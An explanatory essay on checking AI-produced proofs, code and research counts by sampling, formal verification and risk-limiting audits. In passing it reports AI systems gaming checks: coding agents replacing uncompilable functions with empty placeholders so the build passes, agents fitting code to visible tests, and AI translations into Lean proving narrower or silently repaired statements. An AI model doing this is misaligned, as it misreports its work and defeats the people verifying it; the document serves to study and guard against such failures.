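Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps from N, so the fraction is the share of possible samples that contain no false step. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) uses this formula to work out whether spot-checks would reveal tampering in a compressed copy of an AI model. Liu and Tsai show that P lies between 1 − e^(−km/N) and km/N, so the sample has to grow in proportion to N/m. Spot-checks work worst when errors are rare, and they prefer to redo the whole computation where possible.

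For a proof of 1,000 steps, the formula gives:

| False steps | Chance that 100 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 5 | 41% | 450 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 50 | over 99% | 57 |

Because one false step can be fatal to a proof, someone checking it has to plan for the first row of the table, while the auditors of Alice's 1,000-ballot election could plan for the last. Longer proofs also need larger samples. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false step in a 10,000-step proof, a checker has to check 9,500 steps, whereas the sample needed for a robust computation does not grow with its length.

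### False steps in proofs of true theorems

A false step removes the proof's guarantee, but the theorem may still be true. Mathematicians often find errors in published proofs and repair them. The largest recent test of this is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. Its original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

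In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version that a computer had checked in full. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published articles were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses, but 34 departures from the published record were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) describes how the project reached the theorem by another route.

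If each of the 34 departures was on a different page, someone who read 100 random pages would have had about a 20% chance of seeing one. Even then, they would not have known whether the classification was false. A misread ballot can move the lead by at most two votes, but no one can set a limit in advance on the damage from a false step. The only way to find out whether the step matters is to try to repair the proof, which may take new mathematics.

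The classification may be too reassuring an example, because mathematicians had relied on it for decades and had already repaired some of its worst gaps. AI proofs are newer. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of results from an internal model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 others that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at the frontier. So most of the errors known by then were repairable, although four days is too short to find the subtle ones.

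### Building a margin with the PCP theorem

In 1992 six computer scientists showed how to give any formal proof a margin by rewriting it so that a few random checks are enough, however long the proof is. They called this format a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP. Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* tells the history.

Each check reads only a few symbols of the rewritten proof. If the original proof is valid and the producer has encoded it correctly, every check passes. If the statement is false, at least a fixed share of the possible checks fail, whatever the producer writes. The number of checks needed comes from the same formula as for a robust computation, with this share in place of ε. If half of the possible checks fail, five checks are enough to meet a 5% risk limit.

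The encoding spreads every error over many places. For example, one simple code turns a message of ten bits, each 0 or 1, into a list of 1,024 entries, one for every subset of the ten positions. Each entry shows whether the bits in its subset add up to an even or an odd number. Changing one bit of the message changes the entry for every subset that includes that position, which is half the list.

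A checker can test whether a list is close to a genuine encoding by reading three entries at a time. The entries for two subsets must add up, in the odd-or-even sense, to the entry for the positions that belong to exactly one of the two. In a PCP the message is the proof, and the checker must also test whether it obeys the rules of logic. It writes the rules as equations and adds up a random selection of them. If even one step breaks a rule, half of the possible selections give a wrong total, so a random selection has a 50% chance of exposing the error.

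The drawback is that the encoded proofs are very long. With this simple code, each extra bit doubles the list, so a 300-bit message would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers in the 1990s had more compact codes, but according to Quanta Magazine, a PCP for any practical computation would still have taken thousands of years to produce and filled a hard drive the size of a planet. Later versions, in which the producer and the checker exchange several messages, are efficient enough for cryptocurrency firms to use on large batches of transactions.

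None of this works on a proof in ordinary prose. Mathematicians may call a step obvious, cite a lemma from elsewhere or leave a calculation to the reader. No precise rule determines which English paragraphs count as valid proofs, so the checker has no equations to test. Encoding the text would only protect it against copying errors. The producer needs a fully formal statement and proof, and no human would read the resulting encoding. A PCP can convince people that a theorem has a proof without helping them understand why it is true.

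### When a computer checks every step

Once a formal proof exists, an ordinary program can usually check all of it. Lean, the system that Axiom used, is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This is equivalent to counting every ballot in an election, but it takes so little work that there is no reason to sample.

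Checking a proof by computer can still be difficult. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he recounts in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. A modern probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) might in principle let the next reader do without such a machine. But even without a PCP, the check took computer time instead of years of experts' time.

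The kernel can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates one, since fixed, that let a bogus proof pass. Users must also confirm that the code contains no "sorry", the keyword that stands in for a missing proof, and that it adds no axioms to Lean's standard three, though software can do both checks.

A computer cannot so easily settle whether the formal statement is the theorem that people care about. Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would discover this mistake because nobody could complete a proof. A mistake that makes the statement weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the statement may be easier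 to prove.

Buzzard reports that, of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves a conjecture from 1960 in full generality, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not promised that the code would cover the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

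A short statement can depend on many definitions. Stating the classification of finite simple groups requires defining each of the 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern. Buzzard puts the essential definitions at about 5,600 lines and had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, requires more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard mathematics library.

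Sampling does not help here either. One wrong definition can change what the theorem means, and a reader would have to check 5,320 of the 5,600 lines for a 95% chance of finding one bad line. It makes more sense to read all 5,600, which is a big job but much smaller than reading the 43.1 million lines of proof.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification's formal statement is right is that Axiom proved it. If the definition of one exceptional group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But if a definition were loose enough to let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker but still true, and the proof would still succeed.

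### Matching the formal statement to the claim

Fidelity means that the computer checked the same claim the reader cares about. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) distinguish the author's claim, the formal version that a tool checks, and the tool's verdict. When Lean accepts a proof, the formal version is true, but Lean cannot check whether that version matches the author's claim.

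They also distinguish two levels of fidelity. A formal version is faithful to the statement if it proves the same claim, with the same conditions and numbers. It is faithful to the argument if it also follows the author's reasoning. Faithfulness to the statement is enough for checking whether the theorem is true, but checking whether the written proof is right requires both.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show that Lean can accept an AI's translation of a proof even when the written proof is wrong. They gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a proof that rests on the wrong factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT instead returned a valid proof based on the right factors, and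 Lean accepted it.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. In one lemma, the written proof controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean result needs m + 5, so it is weaker. In another place, both the bound and the method of proving it differ. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review.

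These mismatches don't matter to a reader who relies only on the theorem, because the Lean proof does not depend on the stronger lemma. They do matter to a mathematician who uses the paper's lemma elsewhere with m + 4 derivatives, since nobody has formally checked that version.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no AI translator can be faithful on every possible text. This worst-case result does not show that ordinary papers are hard to translate. However, Eigner and colleagues mention a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mainly on other AI systems to check the meaning. Many of its formal statements turned out to be wrong.

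Eigner and colleagues propose a procedure for checking fidelity. The researcher fixes the list of claims before any tool runs, so that an AI system cannot replace a claim with an easier one unnoticed. An auditor, which may be another AI system, sees only the claims, the source and the finished code. The auditor translates the code back into plain sentences and compares them with the claims. It also changes one condition or number at a time and repeats the check. If the proof still passes after a change that should have broken it, the formal version never used that condition.

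People still have to settle some questions of meaning. In a small trial, one claim was that the maximum of xe^(−x) for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is rounded. The software tested both readings, and Lean refuted the first and proved the second, but only the author could say which was intended.

The trial covered two claims and stopped before the fidelity audit, so it doesn't show how many mismatches the procedure would catch. The same AI system also wrote the code for all three tools. If it misunderstood a claim, it could make the same mistake in each tool, and their results would match despite the error.

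### Checking the proof as written

To check whether a paper's own argument works, researchers need a tool that does not quietly repair it. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) describes one for statistics papers. KAPPA is a set of AI agents that translate each result and its proof into Lean. One agent drafts the formal statement, and another compares it with the paper before work on the proof begins. The software then records a fingerprint of the statement so that nobody can change it unnoticed.

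The agents must follow the paper's reasoning step by step. When they can't justify a step, they record a gap and carry on with the rest. A second agent has to confirm any suspected error, if possible with a counterexample that Lean accepts. Each result ends up with one of four verdicts:

- Verified, with nothing left to assume.
- Verified on condition that certain named results, such as a lemma cited from another paper, are true.
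- Issue recorded, with the place in the paper and the type of problem.
- Unfinished, with the reason.

The reports also distinguish a false conclusion from a faulty argument for a true one. In one test paper, a lemma states that the sample variance of a set of numbers never exceeds the average of their squares. For the numbers 1 and −1, the variance is 2 and the average of the squares is 1, so the lemma is false. A corollary uses the lemma to argue that the variance is at most 2 when all the numbers lie between −1 and 1. That conclusion is true, but the proof fails. KAPPA reported the lemma as an error and identified a gap in the corollary's proof.

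She and Wang wrote down the expected answers before each run. On three short test papers, 14 of KAPPA's 16 verdicts matched the expected answer or one they had listed as acceptable. Each run took 71 to 82 minutes and cost $9.85 to $14.74.

They also tried KAPPA on three published papers whose authors had later issued corrections. The agents had only the original versions and no internet access. In each paper, the agents found the published error at the step identified in the correction, along with other problems that She and Wang confirmed by hand. One paper, on a random sampling method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, describes a corollary as "a direct consequence" of a theorem. KAPPA showed that one of the theorem's conditions fails when a parameter β lies between 2 and about 2.585. The authors' correction, issued seven years after the paper, gives the same range.

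She and Wang tested KAPPA on a small sample of three papers, chosen because they contained known errors. The tests show that KAPPA can find real mistakes, but not how many it would miss in other papers. KAPPA did better than the same language model working with Lean on its own. That model classified fewer results correctly in the longest paper and sometimes reported as proved a statement narrower than the paper's.

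Of three recent published corrections that She and Wang cite, two repair the proof of a true theorem and one corrects a false statement. That fits the classification, but three cases are too few to show how often a theorem with a faulty proof is false.

### One theorem or a whole collection

A claim about a collection of theorems can have a margin, even though a single theorem has none. For example, the claim that fewer than 5% of a set of manuscripts are wrong remains true if a few of them are wrong. Like an election result, this claim depends on a total, and random checks can test it.

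OpenAI's release is an obvious candidate for such an audit. After the three withdrawals, it contained 719 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Eigner and colleagues report that about 42% of the top-line results have Lean formalizations. OpenAI warns in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

Suppose reviewers draw 59 manuscripts at random, check each one completely and find nothing wrong. If 5% or more of the collection were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be at most:

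0.95^59 = 4.8%

The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the manuscripts are wrong. The same 59 checks would be enough for a collection of any size.

This does not certify any single theorem. Up to 35 of the 719 manuscripts could still be wrong, and someone who wants to use a theorem from outside the sample cannot tell whether its manuscript is one of them. Each manuscript has only an 8% chance of being in the sample. If only one of the 719 were wrong, the reviewers would have to check 684 for a 95% chance of finding it. Errors may also be more common in the most difficult results, which are the ones people most want to rely on. Those results need individual checks, whatever the collection's overall error rate.

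Reviewers also have to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Leech and colleagues counted 17 proofs that OpenAI had withdrawn or repaired. If each was in a different manuscript and all 17 count as failures, a sample of 59 from the original 722 would have had only a 23% chance of containing no failures. If only the three withdrawals count, the chance rises to 77%. Reviewers who expect an occasional failure can make 93 checks, which would let them allow one failure and still keep the 5% limit at 95% confidence.

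For manuscripts with Lean code, reviewers could start with a quicker check of whether the code states the main theorem. Xena counted about 38 of 290 cases where it does not, so a random sample of 59 would turn up about eight, which would be a useful warning about the collection. A reader who needs one particular theorem would do better to compare its formal statement with the paper instead of sampling.

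At least one research project has already used random audits on AI mathematics. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026), AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI found and proved results about ways of compressing sequences of symbols. Each result had to pass a blind review by the other company's model and had a 10% chance of also receiving an independent audit. On their own, these random audits would miss at least 90% of flawed results. Mayer did not depend on them, because agents also formalized the paper's own results in Lean and OpenAI's model audited the whole paper four times. Three of those four audits found errors, which the project then corrected. Over many results, the random audits could still show how often the blind reviews let a mistake through.

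## Code, where the outcome is behaviour

People want different things from the same program, such as one that calculates a company's payroll. An employee wants this month's figure to be right. The company wants wrong figures to be rare from month to month, and its security staff want to know that no outsider can make the program send them money. A program could meet the first two wishes and fail the third, so an auditor has to decide which claim is the reported outcome before choosing how to test it.

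### Testing for a failure rate

The company's claim that fewer than one run in 1,000 gives a wrong answer is the most like an election result. It can be true even if a few runs go wrong, so random sampling can test it. Each run is a sampling unit, and the checker draws runs in proportion to how often users will ask for them.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe a case from nuclear power. Software had to shut a reactor down whenever the sensor readings called for it, and the design requirement was a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 such demands. This was a modest target because a simpler backup system without software could also shut the reactor down. The utility offered to run the software on 5,000 simulated demands. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or worse, the chance that 4,603 demands in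 a row all succeed is at most:

0.999^4,603 ≈ 1%

If a program handles 4,603 demands without a failure, we can be 99% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, which corresponds to a risk limit of 1%. The formula is the same as for robust computations, and the length of the program again makes no difference. According to the University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy*, EDF Energy has introduced statistical testing methods developed at the university into the UK nuclear plants it runs.

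One failure doesn't disprove the claim, since 6,636 demands with a single failure would support the same bound. But regulators will not license a reactor system with a known fault, so engineers have to repair it and test again. Littlewood and Wright show that requiring the repaired software to pass the same 4,603 demands can be too lenient because it ignores the earlier failure, even though it also gives no credit for the earlier successes. Software that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing each test. Over 100 tests with no repairs, it would have a 63% chance of passing at least once. An AI agent that can repeatedly rewrite and resubmit a program could easily make 100 attempts overnight.

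Their alternative is to count every failure since testing began. If the first failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the repaired software must pass 5,635 more in a row. If it comes on the 4,602nd, 2,033 more are enough. The calculation is Bayesian and assumes at the start that every failure rate is equally likely, so it has the same weakness as the Bayesian election audits. If software fails once in 1,000 demands on average and the repair doesn't improve it, it has a 1.6% chance of being accepted by the end of the second test. A checker who wants a firm 1% limit can allow a risk of 0.5% on the first attempt and halve it on each later one. The first test then takes 5,296 demands, and each new attempt takes about 693 more than the last.

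### One failure in a billion

Some software has to be far more reliable than this. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight control system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours between failures, so engineers testing a single copy would wait over 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. To show with 99% confidence that fewer than one run in a billion fails, a checker needs 4.6 billion runs without a failure.

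*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same limit by calculating what a failure-free record implies about future reliability. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the software and sees it run for t hours without failure, the chance that it will survive another s hours is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, that is 50% for the next 1,000 hours but only 9% for the next 10,000. Testing therefore supports confident predictions only over periods much shorter than the test. Yet the aviation requirement of one failure per billion hours is reasonable, because even at that rate, by the paper's figures, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

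Finding and repairing bugs does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and those that rarely cause failures remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Another idea is to have several teams write the same program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli point out that the assumption of independence is the weak part of this argument. Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Three versions written by the same AI model are presumably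 even less independent.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for software that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait of 1.1 million years would shrink to 16 days. They set this case aside because flight controls take ten or more inputs a second. But much AI-written code doesn't have to wait for real-time inputs. A function that converts a data file in a millisecond could be run 4.6 billion times in under 80 minutes on 1,000 processors, though it would then be difficult to know whether all the answers were right.

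### When the tests do not match real use

In the reactor case, everyone accepted that the simulator produced demands like those the real reactor would make, and that observers could tell whether the software had responded correctly. The 99% figure depends on both being true. It also requires that one demand doesn't affect the next, which is reasonable for a system that starts afresh after each shutdown but not for a program that slowly fills its memory.

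A program's failure rate depends on the setting in which it runs. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from site to site, and that nobody knows how to convert a rate measured at one site into a rate for another. Suppose a program gives a wrong answer only when the date is February 29. Over four years of steady use, one run in 1,461 fails, so the claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 runs is true, even though every run on February 29 fails.

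Programmers usually write tests for the cases they think of, which is a good way to find bugs. But the cases they forget to test are often ones they also forgot to handle, so the share of these tests that pass can't be used to estimate how often the code fails.

A producer who has seen the tests can do more harm, because a program can store the expected answers. Even an agent that doesn't intend to cheat fits its code to the tests if it keeps changing the code until they pass. The checker needs to freeze the program before drawing the inputs, just as election officials publish their results before rolling the dice for the audit.

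### Checking the answer instead of the program

The employee's claim is narrower because it concerns a single answer. For some tasks, checking an answer takes much less work than producing it. Anyone can check a subtraction by adding back the number taken away. A more powerful example is a test for matrix multiplication that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. *Lecture 13* (Rao, 2024) explains the test with a short proof.

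A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two tables that each have n rows and n columns by the textbook method takes n³ multiplications, or a billion if n is 1,000. Suppose a program reports that A times B equals C. The checker then does the following:

1. Toss a coin n times to make a list r of n numbers, each 0 or 1.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r, and reject C if the two final lists differ.

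Multiplying an n-by-n table by a list takes only n² multiplications. One trial does this three times, so with n = 1,000 it takes three million multiplications. If C is right, the lists always match.

For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program's answer, C, has 51 in place of 50. If the coin tosses give r = (0, 1), the checker gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C, so it rejects C. If they give r = (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the checker misses the error. The wrong number is in the second column, so a trial catches it whenever the second coin toss gives a 1, which happens half the time.

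The same reasoning covers any number of errors. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D contains at least one number d that isn't zero, in some row i and column j. A trial misses the error only if D times r is a list of zeros. Entry i of that list is:

d × r_j + (a sum that depends on the other coin tosses)

Imagine tossing the coin for r_j last. The sum is already fixed, and only one value of r_j can cancel it. The coin gives that value at most half the time, so each trial misses a wrong answer with probability at most 1/2. If the checker tosses new coins for every trial, the chance that 20 trials all miss is at most:

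(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

This is just under one in a million. The 20 trials take 60 million multiplications, against a billion for doing the whole calculation again.

Sampling individual entries would be much less effective, since a checker would have to recalculate 950,000 of the million to have a 95% chance of finding a single wrong one. Each trial of Freivalds' test combines all the entries, so a single error affects half the possible trials. This lets the test work without a margin, much as the PCP encoding does for proofs. The checker must toss the coins after the program has delivered C, since a producer who knew r could put errors where the test would miss them.

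Freivalds' test checks a program's answer without examining its code. The guarantee holds for the tested answer even if the program is full of bugs or its producer is dishonest, but each new answer needs its own trials. Engineers use related checks on numerical software. *Tests and Tolerances for High-Performance Software-Implemented Fault Detection*, by Turmon, Granat and colleagues, uses checksums to detect errors in matrix and Fourier routines, including errors from hardware faults that corrupt data during a calculation. Because computers round most numbers, two correct calculations may differ slightly, so the checker has to allow some tolerance, and errors smaller than the tolerance can pass.

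The main limitation is that few tasks have such a test. A sorted list is easy to check, because it must be in order and contain the same items as before. But an employee cannot use a short equation to check whether a payroll program has applied the tax rules correctly. Even for matrices, the test can confirm only that C is the product of A and B, not that A and B were the right matrices to multiply.

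### Using the old program as the record

If an AI system rewrites an existing program, the old version can serve as the trusted record. A checker can draw random inputs from real use, run both versions on them and compare the outputs. If the outputs match on all 4,603 inputs, the checker can conclude with 99% confidence that the versions differ on fewer than one use in 1,000.

In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun's creator describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, the model that wrote the code. Around 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and they converted 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year.

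The change added more than a million lines, so Sumner relied mostly on Bun's existing test suite. On Linux it contained 60,624 tests with 1,386,826 individual checks. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on both versions. The agents did not delete or skip any of them, and Sumner confirmed that they were running. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to assume that it was wrong. Sumner also read a lot of the new code alongside the old.

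The reviewers were useful because code could pass an automatic check and still be wrong. They caught one piece of code that compiled but would have freed the same block of memory twice. When Sumner asked the agents to make all the code compile, they replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders. Sumner changed the instructions to stop this.

Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms, but the rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions (faults in things that had worked before). In one case, a necessary step sat inside a debugging check, so it ran in debug builds but not in release builds. This broke a feature that updates web pages while a developer edits them. In another, a leftover placeholder cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Sumner's team has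 fixed all 19 regressions.

Nineteen regressions is a small number for a program of this size. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June 2026, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy, which confirms that the new version is in wide use. This is good evidence that the rewrite works for most people, but it doesn't measure the failure rate.

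The test results don't provide that number either. If the 60,624 tests had been a random sample of real use, and the agents had never seen them, a clean pass would have put the failure rate below about 1 in 13,000 with 99% confidence. But programmers chose the tests, and the agents read each failure and changed the code until it went away, so the work could only end with every test passing. To get a failure rate, a checker could freeze the code and run both versions on a new random sample of users' projects.

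After the merge, Sumner's team began fuzzing the parts of Bun that read files, which means feeding them huge numbers of unusual inputs to provoke errors. The fuzzer has made 100 billion runs and led to about 15 fixes. That is far more than the 4.6 billion runs needed for a one-in-a-billion bound, but the fuzzer doesn't draw its inputs from ordinary use, and it is better at detecting crashes than wrong answers.

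The old program is also an imperfect record of correct behaviour. The new version of Bun fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, and a strict comparison would count many of those fixes as errors. One old test expected Bun to report an error when it read data nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version failed this test because it needed less memory and read the data successfully. The agents also copied at least one mistake from the Zig code into Rust, and a comparison cannot reveal a fault that gives the same wrong output in both versions. A checker would have to investigate each mismatch, and could claim only that the new program does what the old one did.

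### Why sampling gives little assurance about security

The security staff have the hardest claim to check, because one exploitable flaw makes it false. The Rust version of Bun has about 780,000 lines. If only one line is bad, someone who reads a random tenth of them has a 10% chance of seeing it, as with a single false step in a proof. Many flaws also come from how distant parts of a program interact, so a reader might see one of the lines involved and find nothing wrong with it.

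Sampling runs of the program is no better. An attacker needs only one flaw and can choose the input that triggers it, whereas someone rigging an election has to alter enough ballots to overcome the margin. Suppose a program skips its password check whenever a message contains one particular 64-bit number. A tester who ran it 4.6 billion times with random numbers would have about a one-in-four-billion chance of hitting that number. The program would practically never fail in ordinary use, but an attacker who knew the number would get in on the first attempt. The faults that appear once in 5,000 years of normal running are just as dangerous if an attacker can find and trigger them.

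Checks that cover every line are more useful here. Rust's compiler rejects several common memory errors, such as using memory after the program has released it. Programmers can bypass some of these protections in blocks marked "unsafe", which contain about 27,000 lines of Bun, or 4% of its Rust code. Reviewers looking for memory errors can therefore concentrate on those blocks and the code around them. But the compiler accepts code with a missing permission check, because Rust's rules don't cover who should have access. Bun has also been through 11 rounds of AI security review since the merge. Such reviews find real flaws, but no formula gives the chance that a flaw remains when a review finds nothing.

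### How researchers check AI-written code

Few researchers who use AI-written code report anything as systematic as the tests on Bun. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analyzed a survey from July and August 2025. Researchers who write code described one recent task for which they had used an AI tool, and explained how they decided whether the result was acceptable. Of the 527 accounts, 506 were clear enough to classify. Nearly all came from the United States, mostly from universities, and the typical respondent had six years of programming experience. Many accounts mentioned more than one kind of check:

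| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Ran a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague to review it | 2.0% |

Running the code reveals crashes, but a script can run without crashing and still average the wrong column of a spreadsheet. Comparing the output with a known result comes closest to using a trusted record, and only one account in 13 mentioned it.

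These figures probably understate how much checking respondents did, because O'Brien and colleagues counted only what people wrote down. They classified "I tested it" as running the code unless the answer clearly referred to a test suite. Asked about their general programming habits, 28.7% said they used unit tests, which check small parts of a program, at least about half the time. The answers are also more than a year old, and most respondents were using ChatGPT rather than agents that can write and run tests themselves.

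In the same survey, people's confidence in their evaluation of the AI's output had no reliable connection with the checks they described. It tended to be higher among those who trusted the tool or their own ability to do the task. Less experienced programmers trusted the tool more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more. A researcher's confidence in AI-written code is therefore a poor guide to how well anyone has checked it.

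## Research conclusions, where errors can be counted against a margin

Some research conclusions rest on a count of many judgments, and reviewers can audit such a count much as they would an election. Suppose an AI system labels 10,000 published studies of a medical claim, 5,600 as supporting it and 4,400 as not supporting it. The margin is 12%, as in the comparison of two chatbots, and at least 600 labels must be wrong if most of the studies don't actually support the claim.

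### Checking 10,000 labels

The AI system hands over all its labels. A reviewer then draws studies at random, reads each one and compares it with its label. With a 5% risk limit, the reviewer can use the Kaplan-Markov formula with the usual inflation factor, 1.03905. Each label that matches multiplies the measured risk by 1 − 0.12/2.0781, or 0.9423. As with the chatbots, 51 matches in a row are enough:

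0.9423^51 ≈ 4.8%

Now suppose the sample includes one study that the AI system wrongly counted as support. This is a two-vote overstatement, so the reviewer divides the measured risk by 1 − 1/1.03905, or 0.0376, which makes it almost 27 times as large. The reviewer needs 106 checks to bring it back down:

0.9423^106 / 0.0376 ≈ 4.9%

Other errors have smaller or larger effects:

| Errors in the sample | Checks needed |
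|---|---|
| None | 51 |
| One supporting study counted as not supporting | 40 |
| One irrelevant study counted as support | 62 |
| One non-supporting study counted as support | 106 |
| Two non-supporting studies counted as support | 161 |
| Three non-supporting studies counted as support | 216 |

Each study wrongly counted as support adds about 55 checks. If more than about 1.8% of the labels have this error, the audit will probably end in a full check, even though the majority could still hold at an error rate of nearly 6%.

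The reviewer can avoid this by expecting errors from the start. Suppose the AI system gets 5% of the labels wrong, half in each direction, so the lead is unchanged. With the usual inflation factor, the measured risk tends to grow, and the reviewer will probably have to read all 10,000 studies. If the reviewer sets the factor to 2 before drawing the sample, an error-free audit takes 99 checks instead of 51, but an audit with this many errors takes only about 130 on average.

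The list of studies needs a separate check for missing studies. If the AI system's search missed 1,200 studies that don't support the claim, the true split is even, and no sample from the 10,000 can reveal the omission. The reviewer could run another search and look for studies missing from the list.

Even a complete and accurate count shows only how many studies are on each side, with a trial of 40 patients counting as much as one of 40,000. Researchers who combine studies usually give larger ones more weight, so an audit of their result has to do the same.

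### Weighting items by value

Accountants have the same problem, because an error in a large invoice matters more than one in a small invoice. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the election method to company accounts. In its setting, an auditor has an AI system that predicts which transactions are wrong, but nobody knows how accurate the predictions will be for a new company. The auditor therefore wants to benefit from good predictions without having to trust them.

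Suppose a company has 1,000 invoices worth $10 million in total. Eighty are for $100,000 each, and the other 920 total $2 million. If five of the large invoices are completely false, 5% of the money is false but only 0.5% of the invoices are. An auditor who picks invoices at random, with each equally likely to be chosen, must read 450 to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. If the auditor instead makes each invoice's chance of being picked proportional to its value, each draw has a 5% chance of finding a false one, so 59 draws are enough.

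The method estimates m*, the share of the total value that is wrong. It is the sum of π(i)f(i) over all transactions, where π(i) is transaction i's share of the total reported value and f(i) is the fraction of its own value that is wrong. If the reported total is $10 million, an invoice for $100,000 that should have been for $50,000 has π = 0.01 and f = 0.5. The fractions are never negative, so an invoice that is too high and another that is too low both add to m*, whereas in an election audit errors in opposite directions can cancel.

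As in RiLACS, a gambler bets against every possible value m of the total error at once. The stake against m after t transactions is:

W_t(m) = W_(t−1)(m) × [1 + λ_t(m)(Z_t − μ_t(m))]

As before, λ_t(m) sets the size of the bet. μ_t(m) is the error that the unread transactions must still contain if m is right. Z_t is what the auditor has just found, adjusted for how likely the auditor was to draw that transaction:

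Z_t = f(I_t) × π(I_t) / q_t(I_t)

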